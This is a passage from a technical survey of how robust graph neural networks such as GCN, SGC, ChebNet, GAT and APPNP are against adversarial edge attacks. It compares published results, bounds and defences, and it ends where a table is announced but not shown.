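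All three rankings use Nettack, whose surrogate model resembles GCN more than it resembles GAT, APPNP, GraphSAGE or GIN. This cannot explain why the rankings differ, but it may bias them all in the same direction. Ngo and colleagues saw how much such a resemblance can matter when they computed PR-BCD attacks on a GCN. PR-BCD was among the strongest attacks against GCN on Cora and Citeseer, but in evasion tests against GIN, GraphSAGE and PNA it no longer beat a simpler gradient attack. Part of GraphSAGE's robustness advantage over GCN may therefore come from its being less similar to the surrogate, and an attacker who knew the model could eliminate that part.

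## What to expect from GCN, SGC and ChebNet

GCN, SGC and ChebNet weight each neighbour using only the graph's links, so a false neighbour counts as much as a true one with the same number of links, however unsuitable its features. GCN and SGC are about equally easy to attack by adding edges. ChebNet has separate learned weights for a node's own features, which can make it much harder to attack, but the evidence so far comes from only some graphs and from attacks computed on other models.

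### How far one false neighbour can move the result

In the earlier example, a target and its three neighbours all had the value 1, and a false neighbour with the value $-1$ lowered their average to 0.6. If the false neighbour has the value $-M$ instead, the average becomes

$$\frac{1+1+1+1-M}{5} = \frac{4-M}{5}.$$

This is zero at $M=4$ and $-19.2$ at $M=100$. A single neighbour can move the result by any amount, no matter how many true neighbours there are.

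Statisticians measure this weakness by the breakdown point, the smallest share of false values that can move a result arbitrarily far. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, applied the idea to GNNs. Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the set of $n$ true values that a node combines, including its own, and let $\tilde{\mathcal{N}}$ be a set of $m$ false values. The breakdown point of an aggregation function $f$ is

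$$\epsilon(f) = \min_m\Big\{\frac{m}{n+m} : \sup_{|\tilde{\mathcal{N}}|=m} \big|f(\mathcal{N}\cup\tilde{\mathcal{N}})-f(\mathcal{N})\big| = \infty\Big\}.$$

One false value is enough to break a weighted mean, so its breakdown point is $1/(n+1)$ (1/5 in the example), the lowest possible. The median's breakdown point is 1/2. The median of 1, 1, 1, 1 and $-M$ is still 1, and it stays 1 until the attacker adds a fourth false neighbour. A trimmed mean, which discards a share $\alpha$ of the values at each end and averages the rest, lies in between. With $\alpha=0.2$, it would withstand one false neighbour in the example but not two.

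Removing a neighbour cannot push a mean to infinity, which suggests that adding edges is the stronger attack. Chen and colleagues tested this by training a two-layer GCN and trying every possible single-edge change at every node. Adding one edge could change the prediction for 79.6% of nodes on Cora and 84.7% on Citeseer, while deleting one could do so for only 14.3% and 13.8%. Every node that could be flipped by deleting an edge could also be flipped by adding one. One of the flipped nodes on Cora had degree 12 and shared its class with every node within two hops.

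These figures are much higher than the 29.6% of GCN's targets that Nettack flipped with one change in Ngo and colleagues' evasion test on Cora. The two teams used different targets, and Nettack rejects changes that would be too noticeable, but the gap still suggests that an attack computed on a surrogate model misses many edges that would have worked.

The breakdown point explains why one edge can be enough for an attack to succeed, but it assumes that the attacker can introduce values of any size. Word features are usually 0 or 1, and a structural attacker is limited to existing nodes. The breakdown point also doesn't distinguish between GCN, SGC and ChebNet, because each sums its neighbours' features with fixed weights and so breaks down at the first unbounded value.

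Chen and colleagues also replaced GCN's weighted mean with a median. The change did not reduce accuracy on clean Cora (87.0% with the median, 86.6% with the mean). To score robustness to Nettack, they multiplied the accuracy at each budget from one to five changes by that budget and added up the results, so a perfect model would score 15. The median raised GCN's score on Cora from 2.05 to 4.59, still under a third of the maximum.

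Later tests of the median gave conflicting results, possibly because their attack budgets differed. In *Spectral Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Network* (2022), Li, Peng and colleagues allowed as many changes as the target had neighbours. On Cora, the median version classified 31.7% of the targets correctly and GCN 5.3%. Miller and colleagues allowed five changes regardless of degree, and Nettack succeeded on 93.6% of the median version's targets and 92.8% of GCN's. When the budget equals the degree, the true values still outnumber the false ones by one, because the node's own value is also counted. Five false neighbours are enough to remove that majority at a typical Cora node. Li and colleagues also attacked after training, while Miller and colleagues attacked before it.

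GCN's weights give the attacker one more advantage, because $\hat{A}$ gives more weight to neighbours with fewer links. If a target with three neighbours gains a false fourth that has one other link, the false neighbour's weight is $1/\sqrt{5\cdot 3}\approx 0.26$, more than the 0.20 that the target's own features get. With 19 other links, the false neighbour's weight would be only $1/\sqrt{5\cdot 21}\approx 0.10$.

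### What GCN lost when it was derived from ChebNet

Kipf and Welling turned a first-order ChebNet into GCN in two steps. They tied the weights for a node's own features to those for its neighbours, then replaced the resulting factor $I+D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$ with $\hat{A}$. In a graph where every node has $d$ neighbours, the original factor gives a node's own features a weight of 1 and its neighbours a total weight of 1, so the node's own share is one half. With $\hat{A}$, that share is $1/(d+1)$, or one quarter for a node with three neighbours.

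The effect shows in the small example if the attacker adds $m$ false neighbours of value $-1$. For simplicity, let the model take a plain average of the neighbours, and give the node's own value the coefficient $a$ and that average the coefficient $b$:

$$r(m) = a + b\,\frac{3-m}{3+m}.$$

If $a=b$, as after the first step, this equals $6a/(3+m)$, which shrinks as $m$ grows but stays positive. An average over all the values, like GCN's, is $(4-m)/(4+m)$, which turns negative at the fifth false neighbour. ChebNet can learn any $a$ and $b$. If $b=3a$, the seventh false neighbour flips the result, but if $b$ is no larger than $a$, adding false neighbours never flips it. In the real ChebNet, the total weight of the neighbours grows roughly with the square root of their number, so an attacker who can add unlimited false neighbours could still flip the result.

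Separate weights therefore help only if training puts enough weight on the node's own features, which is more likely when those features predict the class well. Results from Miller and colleagues partly support this. They poisoned the graph with Nettack, targeting only nodes that the model had classified correctly before the attack. The table shows the percentage of these targets that each model misclassified afterward. The second column shows the F1 score (a measure of accuracy averaged over the classes) of a classifier that used only the features.

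| Graph | Features alone (F1) | GCN, 5 changes | ChebNet, 5 changes | GCN, 20 changes | ChebNet, 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 0.87 | 92.0 | 5.6 | 100 | 8.8 |
| Citeseer | 0.75 | 94.4 | 22.4 | 100 | 42.4 |
| Cora | 0.71 | 92.8 | 88.0 | 100 | 98.4 |

ChebNet resisted attack best on PubMed, where the features are most informative, and hardly at all on Cora. But Citeseer's features are only slightly more informative than Cora's, so they can't explain the whole difference in ChebNet's resistance between those two graphs.

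The experiment may also have favoured ChebNet in two ways. Miller and colleagues tuned every model partly on its margins under attack, which would reward ChebNet settings that relied on each node's own features. Nettack chose the false edges using a surrogate model close to GCN, so an adaptive attack on ChebNet might do far more damage. Still, these results are better evidence about ChebNet's design than its low rank in the study by Wu and colleagues, where it misclassified many nodes even without an attack.

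### What the extra hops cost

A higher order $K$ in ChebNet lets more distant edges affect a prediction. If every node has four neighbours and the graph has no cycles, a two-layer GCN reaches the 16 other nodes within two hops of a target, while a two-layer ChebNet with $K=2$ reaches the 160 within four hops.

Kenlay, Thanou and Dong (2021), in *Interpretable Stability Bounds for Spectral Graph Filters*, put a limit on the damage. They study filters of the form $g(S)=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\theta_k S^k$, where $S$ is a matrix such as $\hat{A}$ whose eigenvalues lie between $-1$ and $1$. If $S_p$ is the same matrix after the attack, then

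$$\|g(S)-g(S_p)\| \le C\,\|S-S_p\|, \qquad C=\sum_{k=1}^{K}k\,|\theta_k|.$$

The norm measures the largest change that the attack can cause in the output for features of unit length. The factor $k$ arises because a change in $S$ enters $S^k$ at $k$ places. For $k=2$,

$$S^2-S_p^2 = S(S-S_p)+(S-S_p)S_p,$$

and since neither $S$ nor $S_p$ can lengthen a vector, each term is at most as large as $\|S-S_p\|$.

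Kenlay and colleagues list a stability constant of 1 for a single GCN layer and $K$ for SGC. A two-layer GCN applies $\hat{A}$ twice, as SGC with $K=2$ does, so apart from the learned weights the two have the same constant.

For ChebNet, the constant $C$ depends on the learned coefficients. High-order terms can make it large, especially since $C$ is computed from the coefficients of ordinary powers. The Chebyshev polynomial $T_2(x)=2x^2-1$ contributes 4 times its coefficient, and $T_3(x)=4x^3-3x$ contributes 15 times. The $k=0$ term contributes nothing, because a node's own features don't pass along any edge. A ChebNet that relies mostly on this term can therefore be more stable than a GCN, even though it also uses information from more distant nodes.

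Recent work also suggests that stability depends on a filter's coefficients rather than its order. *Spectral Graph Sparsification Preserves Representation Geometry in Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives a similar constant, again with a factor $k$ for each term, and extends the result to networks with several nonlinear layers. In *Stabilizing Filters for Graph Signal Generation* (2026), filters of order two and four, designed for stability, reacted less to changes in the graph than a first-order filter did. That experiment used models that generate data on a graph, so it shows that high-order filters can be stable but doesn't establish that a trained ChebNet will be.

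The other half of the bound, $\|S-S_p\|$, depends on which edges the attacker changes. For the normalised Laplacian, Kenlay and colleagues bound it by the largest value over all nodes $u$ of an expression that is approximately

$$\frac{\text{added}_u}{\sqrt{d'_u\,m'_u}}+\frac{\text{deleted}_u}{\sqrt{d_u\,m_u}}$$

when degrees change little. The numerators count the edges added and deleted at $u$, $d_u$ is its degree, $m_u$ is the lowest degree among its neighbours, and primes mark values after the attack. Changes do least harm when they join well-connected nodes and are spread over the graph. In tests on random graphs with 100 nodes, a gradient-based attack indeed tended to pick nodes of low degree.

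The bound is of little use for the strongest targeted attacks. It applies only if every node has fewer than twice as many neighbours after the attack as before, so it doesn't cover Zhu and colleagues' Nettack test, in which the attacker could double a target's degree. It also assumes the filter stays fixed, as in evasion attacks, and Kenlay and colleagues found it loose in most of their experiments. One reason is that it must hold for the worst possible features. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) instead measures the change for given features, which can be much smaller than the worst case for the same edges.

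Miller and colleagues' results show no sign that ChebNet's extra hops are a serious weakness, even when the attacker changes only the edges of a target's neighbours, where such a weakness should show. With ten changes, this indirect version of Nettack succeeded on 30.4% of ChebNet's targets on Citeseer and 44.8% on Cora, compared with 68.0% and 56.8% for GCN. However, Nettack's surrogate reaches only two hops, so it can't find attacks that work through longer paths.

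### Attacks computed on SGC's near twin

Nettack's surrogate is an SGC with $K=2$, so a Nettack test is close to an adaptive attack on SGC but a transferred attack on the other models. This makes SGC look weaker by comparison. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) gives an idea of how much weaker.

One SGC served as the surrogate for every attack that needed one. The attacks poisoned the graph with a budget equal to each target's degree. Another attack added and removed edges at random, which requires no surrogate. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 targets that each model classified correctly. Direct attacks change the target's own edges, and indirect attacks change those of its neighbours.

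| Attack | SGC, Citeseer | GCN, Citeseer | SGC, Cora | GCN, Cora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8 | 71.6 | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| Random, direct | 62.0 | 63.6 | 67.5 | 68.8 |
| Nettack, direct | 3.7 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Random, indirect | 71.2 | 71.1 | 80.9 | 83.0 |
| Nettack, indirect | 31.4 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 56.4 |

Direct Nettack reduces both GCN and SGC to near-zero accuracy, so it doesn't show which is more robust. Under indirect Nettack, SGC trails GCN by eight points on both graphs, but under random changes it trails by at most about two. Much of the eight-point gap is therefore probably due to the attack suiting SGC better than GCN. An attacker who used the GCN itself to choose which edges to change might close the gap.

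The missing nonlinearity could also make SGC slightly less robust. When Li, Peng and colleagues attacked after training with GCN as the surrogate, SGC still did slightly worse than GCN, which they attribute to SGC's linearity. Using a GCN surrogate doesn't fully remove SGC's disadvantage under Nettack, because Nettack simplifies the surrogate to a linear model. But they found the same small difference with PGD, a gradient attack that doesn't need this simplification.

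In contrast to these results, SGC ranked first on PubMed under Metattack in the study by Wu and colleagues. Metattack is a global attack, so this doesn't strictly contradict the targeted tests, but the result is hard to trust because SGC's accuracy went up under attack. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) provides more careful evidence in SGC's favour. It computes certificates, which are proofs that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. In one test on Cora-ML, SGC was the only GNN with better guarantees than an MLP, but the certificates cover only poisoned features, not false edges.

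SGC is probably about as vulnerable to structural attacks as GCN, or slightly more so. Someone who picks SGC over GCN for its speed gives up little robustness, because GCN also has very little.

### Adversarial training and learned filters

Adversarial training is a common way to make a model more robust. At every training step, the defender attacks the current model and then trains it on the altered graph. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (Gosch, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) examines whether this works better if the model can also learn how much weight to give each hop.

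The comparison is between GCN and two models that use a learned polynomial, GPRGNN and ChebNetII. GPRGNN first makes a prediction $H=f(X)$ from each node's own features, then computes $\sum_k\gamma_k\hat{A}^kH$ with one learned coefficient $\gamma_k$ per hop, up to ten hops. ChebNetII does the same with Chebyshev polynomials and constrains the coefficients. Unconstrained Chebyshev coefficients behave poorly at high order (*ST-GFM*, 2026).

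Gosch and colleagues attacked each trained model adaptively with PR-BCD and with their own variant, LR-BCD, which also limits the changes at each node to half its degree. The table shows accuracy on Citeseer with an attack budget of 25% of the edges. Adversarial training used LR-BCD.

| Model | Adversarial training | Clean | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | no | 72.0 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
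| GCN | yes | 71.8 | 56.2 | 46.1 |
| ChebNetII | no | 73.1 | 55.7 | 45.6 |
| ChebNetII | yes | 75.7 | 61.7 | 54.0 |
| GPRGNN | no | 74.2 | 50.8 | 45.9 |
| GPRGNN | yes | 73.7 | 70.1 | 60.9 |

Adversarial training raised GPRGNN's accuracy under the LR-BCD attack by 19 points, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. GCN gained 11 points and ended up level with APPNP, which also has a fixed filter. On PubMed, an adversarially trained GPRGNN had 74.7% accuracy under the same attack, compared with 52.8% for an ordinary GCN.

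The advantage of learned filters is less uniform than it appears from the final accuracies. ChebNetII finished ahead of GCN mainly because it started ahead, and adversarial training added only six points to its accuracy under LR-BCD. When the models were trained against PR-BCD instead, ChebNetII gained about as much as GCN under LR-BCD (9.1 points versus 8.6) and about twice as much under PR-BCD (12.2 versus 5.8). Neither learned model is the original ChebNet, which has a whole matrix of weights for each hop, so the original's response to adversarial training is still unknown.

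A flexible filter can also become robust by largely ignoring the graph's edges. When trained against an attacker with no limit per node, GPRGNN learned coefficients typical of a graph whose edges carry no information. With a limit per node, it kept more of the useful averaging over neighbours. The attack used in training therefore has to resemble the one the defender expects.

Gosch and colleagues also warn about a flaw in earlier tests of adversarial training. The training data usually includes the test nodes and their true edges, and the attacker changes the edges only after training. A model could therefore be perfectly robust by storing the clean graph and using it in place of any graph it receives later, without having learned anything about attacks.

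Earlier work on adversarial training used self-training, in which a first model labels the remaining nodes of the clean graph and a second model trains on those labels. For GCN on Cora, most of the apparent benefit of adversarial training came from self-training. GPRGNN, trained in the same way against a very strong attacker, kept almost constant accuracy because it had memorised which label went with which features. Gosch and colleagues avoided this problem in the results above by leaving the test nodes out of the training graph.

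Newer designs build the defence into the filter. *Adaptive Branch Specialization in Spectral-Spatial Graph Neural Networks for Certified Robustness* (2025) combines a ChebNet-style branch trained against structural attacks with another branch trained against feature attacks. A learned gate sets how much each branch contributes for each node. The ChebNet-style branch keeps separate weights for every hop, but a penalty during training pushes it towards smooth outputs, in which neighbouring nodes get similar values.

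*Convex–Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses the filter $I-\hat{A}^2$ to subtract a false neighbour's influence. If the false neighbour $v$ is surrounded by nodes with similar features, the two-hop paths through it carry about $x_v/\sqrt{d_ud_v}$ to the target $u$, as much as GCN receives over the false edge, and the filter subtracts this amount. But the same calculation applies to a true neighbour surrounded by nodes of its own class, so on a homophilous graph the filter would also subtract much of the information that makes the edges useful. Another part of the model must restore that information without restoring the false neighbour's influence.

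## What to expect from GAT

Unlike GCN, GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, so it could give a false neighbour almost none. It rarely seems to do so on the usual citation graphs. GAT can be more accurate than GCN when the attacker uses a model closely related to GCN to choose the false edges, but it is not generally more accurate when the attacker chooses them without a model. In two studies that allowed as many changes as the target had neighbours, GAT classified only 7% to 21% of the targets correctly.

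### How much weight a false neighbour gets

In attack A of the small example, the attacker adds a false neighbour of value $-1$ to a target and three neighbours of value 1. GAT's softmax weights add up to 1 over all five, so if the false neighbour gets weight $a$, the result is

$$(1-a)\cdot 1 + a\cdot(-1) = 1-2a.$$

This is 0.9 at $a=0.05$, 0.6 at equal weights ($a=0.2$) and 0 at $a=0.5$. If the four true values have equal scores and the false neighbour's score is higher by $s$, then

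$$a=\frac{e^s}{4+e^s}.$$

A weight of 0.05 requires a score about 1.6 below the others, and a weight of 0.5 requires one about 1.4 above them.

Attention can therefore make an attack harder or easier. At a weight of 0.05, the attacker would need 19 such neighbours to bring the result to zero, compared with four under a plain average. But attention also lets a single neighbour of value $-1$ outweigh all the others if its score is high enough, which can't happen under a plain average. More true neighbours offer little protection, because the score advantage the attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of their number, reaching about 2.6 for a target with twelve.

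GAT outputs a weighted mean, as GCN does, and Chen and colleagues identified this as GCN's weakness. GAT's attention scores rise steadily along some direction in feature space, so a neighbour far enough in that direction gets nearly all the weight. If the scores don't depend on the neighbour, GAT takes a plain average. In both cases, its breakdown point is as low as GCN's.

### GAT ranks neighbours the same way for every node

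The score has a further limitation, which Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved. If $\mathbf{q}$ is split into a part $\mathbf{q}_1$ for the target $v$ and a part $\mathbf{q}_2$ for the neighbour $u$, the score becomes

$$\text{LeakyReLU}(\mathbf{q}_1^\top W h_v + \mathbf{q}_2^\top W h_u).$$

The first term is the same for all of $v$'s neighbours, so only the second affects their order. If one node scores higher than another for one target, it therefore scores higher for every target. The target's features affect only how evenly the weights are spread.

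In the small example, protecting one class can therefore expose the other. Suppose that neighbours of value $-1$ score 1.6 lower than neighbours of value 1, and that all scores are positive, so LeakyReLU leaves them unchanged. A target of value 1 is then well protected. But if a target and its three neighbours have the value $-1$ and the attacker adds a neighbour of value 1, the false neighbour gets a weight of about 0.55, which is enough to flip the prediction with one edge. Negative scores would make the weights more even, but neighbours of value 1 would still get more weight than neighbours of value $-1$.

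An attacker who knows the model might also use the ranking to reuse one false neighbour against many targets, since a node with a very high score receives high attention wherever it is attached. Brody and colleagues did not test this. Multiple heads make the attack harder because each head has its own ranking, and the false neighbour would have to score well in several of them.

Brody and colleagues proposed GATv2, which applies the nonlinearity before the final weighted sum:

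$$\text{GATv2 score}=\mathbf{q}^\top\text{LeakyReLU}\big(W[h_v\,\|\,h_u]\big).$$

With this change, different targets can rank the same neighbours differently. GATv2 can even learn to measure similarity. For a single feature $x$, and a LeakyReLU that multiplies negative numbers by 0.2,

$$\text{LeakyReLU}(x_v-x_u)+\text{LeakyReLU}(x_u-x_v)=0.8\,|x_v-x_u|.$$

A negative weight on this sum lowers the score of dissimilar neighbours, whichever class the target belongs to.

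Brody and colleagues showed the difference with a task in which each node must find the one neighbour that shares its label. GAT with one head could not fit the training data. With eight heads it fitted the data but did poorly on new graphs, while GATv2 solved the task completely with one head. GATv2 also lost less accuracy than GAT on two larger graphs when the researchers added random edges before training. Random edges are much easier to withstand than edges an attacker chooses, so this result is encouraging for GATv2 but is only weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who knows the model.

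### Why training rarely teaches GAT to reject bad edges

A GAT can give false neighbours low weights, but it has to learn to do so. If it gives all neighbours equal weights, it is close to a GCN. *A Regularized Attention Mechanism for Graph Attention Networks* (2018) reports that trained GATs tend to give all neighbours nearly equal weights on Cora and Citeseer, even at nodes with many neighbours.

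Training on the clean graph does little to teach GAT to give some neighbours less weight than others, because most edges join nodes of the same class. In the versions that Zhu and colleagues used, this is true of 80% of the edges in Cora and PubMed and 74% of those in Citeseer. An evasion attack adds false edges after training, so GAT can't learn from them. A targeted poisoning attack adds them before training, but the few it places around one unlabelled node barely affect the training error.

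Bad edges are also hard to recognise from features alone. Theorists study this with random graphs in which each node belongs to one of two classes and has a feature that noisily indicates its class. Two nodes are linked with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't. *Graph Attention Retrospective* (2022) analyses attention in this model, and its results hold for both homophilous and heterophilous graphs. *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (2024) examines when attention helps on the same kind of random graph.

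A short calculation in this model shows the difficulty. If a node's feature points to the right class with probability $r$, comparing the features at the two ends of an edge correctly tells whether the classes match with probability

$$r^2+(1-r)^2.$$

At $r=0.98$ this is 96%, but at $r=0.7$ it is only 58%. If 80% of the edges are good, about three quarters of those that look bad at $r=0.7$ are good too, so a model that gave them little weight would mostly discard useful information. Later layers have better features to compare because they have averaged over neighbours, but false neighbours have contaminated those averages.

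Attention can therefore best detect false edges when the node features are nearly enough to classify the nodes without the graph. GAT should do well on PubMed, where a classifier that ignores the edges performs better than it does on the other two citation graphs. But in Zhu's Nettack test on PubMed, GAT still classified only 7.2% of the targeted nodes correctly.

### What changes when the attack uses no surrogate

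Li and colleagues also included GAT in their experiment comparing SGC with GCN, which helps separate the effect of attention from the effect of using an attack poorly matched to GAT. Nettack used an SGC surrogate, but two other attacks used no model. One made random changes, and the other, DICE ("Disconnect Internally, Connect Externally"), removed edges within a class and added edges between classes. The table shows the percentage of targets each model classified correctly after poisoning.

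| Attack | GCN, Cora | GAT, Cora | GCN, Citeseer | GAT, Citeseer | GCN, PubMed | GAT, PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5 | 84.2 | 71.6 | 72.1 | 86.5 | 85.3 |
| Random | 68.8 | 69.7 | 63.6 | 59.0 | 78.2 | 75.0 |
| DICE | 60.2 | 61.8 | 57.8 | 54.6 | 67.1 | 57.8 |
| Nettack | 2.4 | 17.6 | 6.0 | 20.5 | 3.4 | 10.9 |

Under Nettack, GAT beats GCN by 7 to 15 points. Under the two attacks without a surrogate, it is slightly ahead on Cora and behind on the other two graphs, by as much as 9 points under DICE on PubMed. If attention were good at rejecting neighbours from the wrong class, GAT should have done better under DICE. GAT more likely leads under Nettack because that attack is better suited to GCN.

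One reason could be that GCN gives extra weight to neighbours with few links, while GAT's weights don't depend on degree. Nettack's surrogate shares GCN's weighting, which favours choosing such nodes. On a Facebook graph and a patent graph, Zhu and colleagues found that almost all of Nettack's effective changes used nodes with one or two links. These nodes lose part of their advantage when the attack is applied to GAT. An attacker who worked on GAT directly would choose nodes by attention score instead.

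### Why GAT leads one Nettack ranking and comes last in another

Zhu and colleagues ranked GAT below GCN on Cora, whereas Li and colleagues ranked it well above, although both used the same graph, the same budget rule and about the same share of labelled nodes. Their results for GAT were similar, with 13.9% of targeted nodes still classified correctly in Zhu's study and 17.6% in Li's. Their results for GCN were much further apart, at 18.3% and 2.4%. On Citeseer, the two studies disagree on both models. Details of the training may explain the differences, but we can't tell from the published set-ups.

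The much higher figure of 81.6% on Cora comes from Wu and colleagues, who allowed two changes per target and may have used easier targets. The smaller budget could favour GAT even if attention reduces the weight of false neighbours only a little. Suppose one of the target's three true neighbours already has the value $-1$, so the clean average is 0.5. Two false neighbours of value $-1$ bring a plain average to exactly zero. If attention gives each false neighbour 0.8 times the weight of a true one, the result is still positive:

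$$\frac{3-1-2(0.8)}{4+2(0.8)}\approx 0.07.$$

A third false neighbour makes it negative under both models. So a slight preference for true neighbours can decide many close cases when the budget is small, but very few when it is larger. Budget size can't explain the whole disagreement, because GAT also outperformed GCN in Li's study, where the budget was as large as in Zhu's.

All three teams used transferred attacks, so their results set no lower limit on GAT's accuracy against an attacker who knows the model.

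### What GNNGuard does that learned attention does not

GNNGuard, a defence that Zhu and colleagues tested, removes edges between dissimilar nodes and trains on the remaining graph. It relies on linked nodes being similar, so it fails on heterophilous graphs. The table compares it with GAT after poisoning.

| Model | Cora, Nettack | Citeseer, Nettack | Cora, Metattack | Citeseer, Metattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
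| GAT | 13.9 | 8.9 | 41.7 | 48.4 |
| GNNGuard | 58.3 | 59.4 | 74.2 | 68.1 |

Node features can identify many of Nettack's false edges, but GAT makes little use of them for this. GAT's score adds a term for the target to a term for the neighbour, so it can't directly measure how similar the two are. Its softmax also never gives a neighbour a weight of exactly zero. GATv2 removes the first limitation, but it still has to learn from the data that dissimilarity is suspicious, whereas GNNGuard has that rule built in. On the clean test nodes, however, GNNGuard was less accurate than GAT, by 3.6 points on Cora and 0.8 points on Citeseer.

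An evasion test in *Empowering Graph Representation Learning with Test-Time Graph Transformation* (2022) supports the same conclusion. The best existing method in the comparison, which included GAT, was GCNJaccard, another defence that deletes edges between dissimilar nodes. But deleting edges can also remove genuine ones. GTrans, the new method in that paper, removed 77% of the false edges but also 30% of the original ones. *A Robust graph attention network with dynamic adjusted Graph* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) kept the attention and added a second score to it, based on the assumption that linked nodes have similar features.

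GNNGuard's lead and GAT's lead over GCN both come from tests that used attacks computed on other models. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that most popular defences hardly improve on an undefended model under adaptive attack, so the gap in the table may overstate how much similarity pruning helps.

### Attacks computed on attention itself

An adaptive attack on GAT has to overcome a technical obstacle. Gradient attacks such as PR-BCD need to know how the output would change if an absent edge became slightly present, but GAT computes attention only over edges that exist. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, solved this by giving each possible edge a probability $p_{vu}$ and adding its logarithm to the attention score $w_{vu}$. The weight then becomes

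$$a_{vu}=\frac{p_{vu}\,e^{w_{vu}}}{\sum_k p_{vk}\,e^{w_{vk}}}.$$

An edge with probability 1 counts fully and an edge with probability 0 is ignored, so the model's predictions on ordinary graphs stay the same. For probabilities between 0 and 1, the attacker can follow the gradient to find which false neighbours would receive attention.

Foth and colleagues developed the method for graph transformers, in which a node can attend to nodes it has no edge to. SAN, one of these transformers, computes attention separately over neighbours and non-neighbours. On artificial graphs with six clusters, SAN classified 76.1% of nodes correctly. Random changes to 1% of the edges reduced its accuracy to 65.7%, and an attack that used gradients only through the attention weights reduced it to 53.9%.

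Another transformer, Polynormer, uses GAT's attention mechanism in its first layers, so it is the closest of the five to GAT. In targeted tests on the same artificial graphs, the adaptive attack did far more damage than Nettack when the budget was at most half the target's number of neighbours. At larger budgets, Nettack was also strong against Polynormer. If GAT behaves similarly, tests with Nettack underestimate its vulnerability most at small budgets. Wu and colleagues allowed two changes, which is within that range for a typical Cora node with four neighbours.

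Models that use attention can differ in robustness. Foth and colleagues also tested GAT and GATv2 on the artificial graphs, taking the strongest of nine attacks for each model. At small budgets, the transformers were more robust than both, though they were also more accurate without an attack. The transformers differed widely on a fake-news task, where the attacker connected extra users to graphs of retweets. With a budget of 10%, the accuracy of a transformer called GRIT fell from 98% to 34.5%, while SAN's accuracy started at 86% and never fell below 77%.

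Attention may matter more under adversarial training. On two fake-news datasets, adversarial training did little for GCN but made Graphormer, one of the least robust transformers, much more robust than an adversarially trained GCN. Foth and colleagues credit Graphormer's ability to learn which nodes to attend to, much as Gosch and colleagues credited learned filters. Adversarial training might also help GAT learn which neighbors to attend to, because it would supply the bad edges that a clean graph lacks. However, GAT may find it harder than GATv2 to learn to reject those edges, because each GAT head ranks neighbors in the same order for every node.

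## What to expect from APPNP and AirGNN

APPNP and AirGNN return to a node's own initial prediction at every step. This limits the damage from false edges, but it makes the node more dependent on its own features, which an attacker may also be able to change. APPNP gives the initial prediction the same share at every node. At the usual setting, that share protects only modestly against false edges and can do a lot of damage when a node's own features are false. AirGNN limits how far the initial prediction can pull the result, so it handles a few corrupted nodes much better, but this limit is little reason to expect it to beat APPNP under a strong structural attack.

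### How a fixed share limits false edges

APPNP repeats the step $Z^{(k+1)} = (1-\alpha)\hat{A}Z^{(k)} + \alpha H$, where $H$ holds the initial predictions. In the small example, let a plain average stand in for $\hat{A}$ and let $\alpha$ be 0.1. Under attack A, which adds one false neighbour, the average is 0.6 and one APPNP step gives

$$0.9\cdot 0.6 + 0.1\cdot 1 = 0.64.$$

With $m$ false neighbours of value $-1$, one step gives

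$$\frac{4-(1-2\alpha)\,m}{4+m}.$$

A plain average ($\alpha=0$) reaches zero at the fourth false neighbour, and APPNP with $\alpha=0.1$ at the fifth. With $\alpha=0.5$ or more, false neighbours of this kind cannot flip the result, however many there are.

Repeating the step does not remove this protection. Klicpera and colleagues show that the predictions converge to

$$Z^{(\infty)} = \alpha\big(I-(1-\alpha)\hat{A}\big)^{-1}H = \alpha\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\alpha)^k\hat{A}^kH.$$

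APPNP gives a node's own prediction a direct weight of $\alpha$ and divides a weight of $\alpha(1-\alpha)^k$ among paths of $k$ steps. If the weights at each node add up to 1 and every initial prediction lies between $-1$ and 1, a target whose own prediction is 1 can't end below $\alpha-(1-\alpha)=2\alpha-1$, whatever edges the attacker adds. This floor is 0.8 for $\alpha=0.9$, but for $\alpha=0.1$ it is $-0.8$, close to the minimum of $-1$. Real scores can also exceed 1, so a neighbour added by the attacker could still outweigh the target's own prediction if its score is very large.

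The choice of $\alpha$ therefore matters more for robustness than the fact that the model is APPNP. Klicpera and colleagues got the best accuracy on clean graphs with values between 0.05 and 0.2, and used 0.1 with ten steps on the citation graphs. At 0.1, paths of more than two steps carry 73% of the weight as the number of steps goes to infinity. Zhu and colleagues got their strong results for APPNP with $\alpha=0.9$, which makes the model close to an MLP.

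Certificates provide evidence for the benefit of a larger share that does not depend on any particular attack. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, studied a close relative of APPNP that runs the spreading to its limit and uses plain averages. Each final score is then a weighted average of all the initial scores, which let them compute the exact worst case for an attacker who may change a limited number of edges at every node. Their standard setting corresponds to $\alpha=0.15$. (They write $\alpha$ for the weight on the neighbours, so their figure is 0.85.)

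Raising the node's own share significantly increased the number of certified nodes and lowered accuracy by at most 0.5%. Bojchevski and Günnemann recommend the largest share that accuracy allows. Their tests probably didn't go as high as Zhu's 0.9, which reduced APPNP's accuracy on clean Cora much more. The certificates assume the initial predictions are fixed, so they cover evasion but not poisoning.

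Poisoned edges can also change the initial predictions, because APPNP trains its neural network $f$ through the spreading steps. A defender could avoid this by training $f$ on features alone and spreading the predictions only afterwards. Klicpera and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy surprisingly little on most of their graphs, but they didn't test the approach under attack.

APPNP's protection can disappear under heavy poisoning. *Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024; a different team from AirGNN's) ran Metattack with budgets of 25%, 50% and 75% of the edges. The table shows percentage accuracy.

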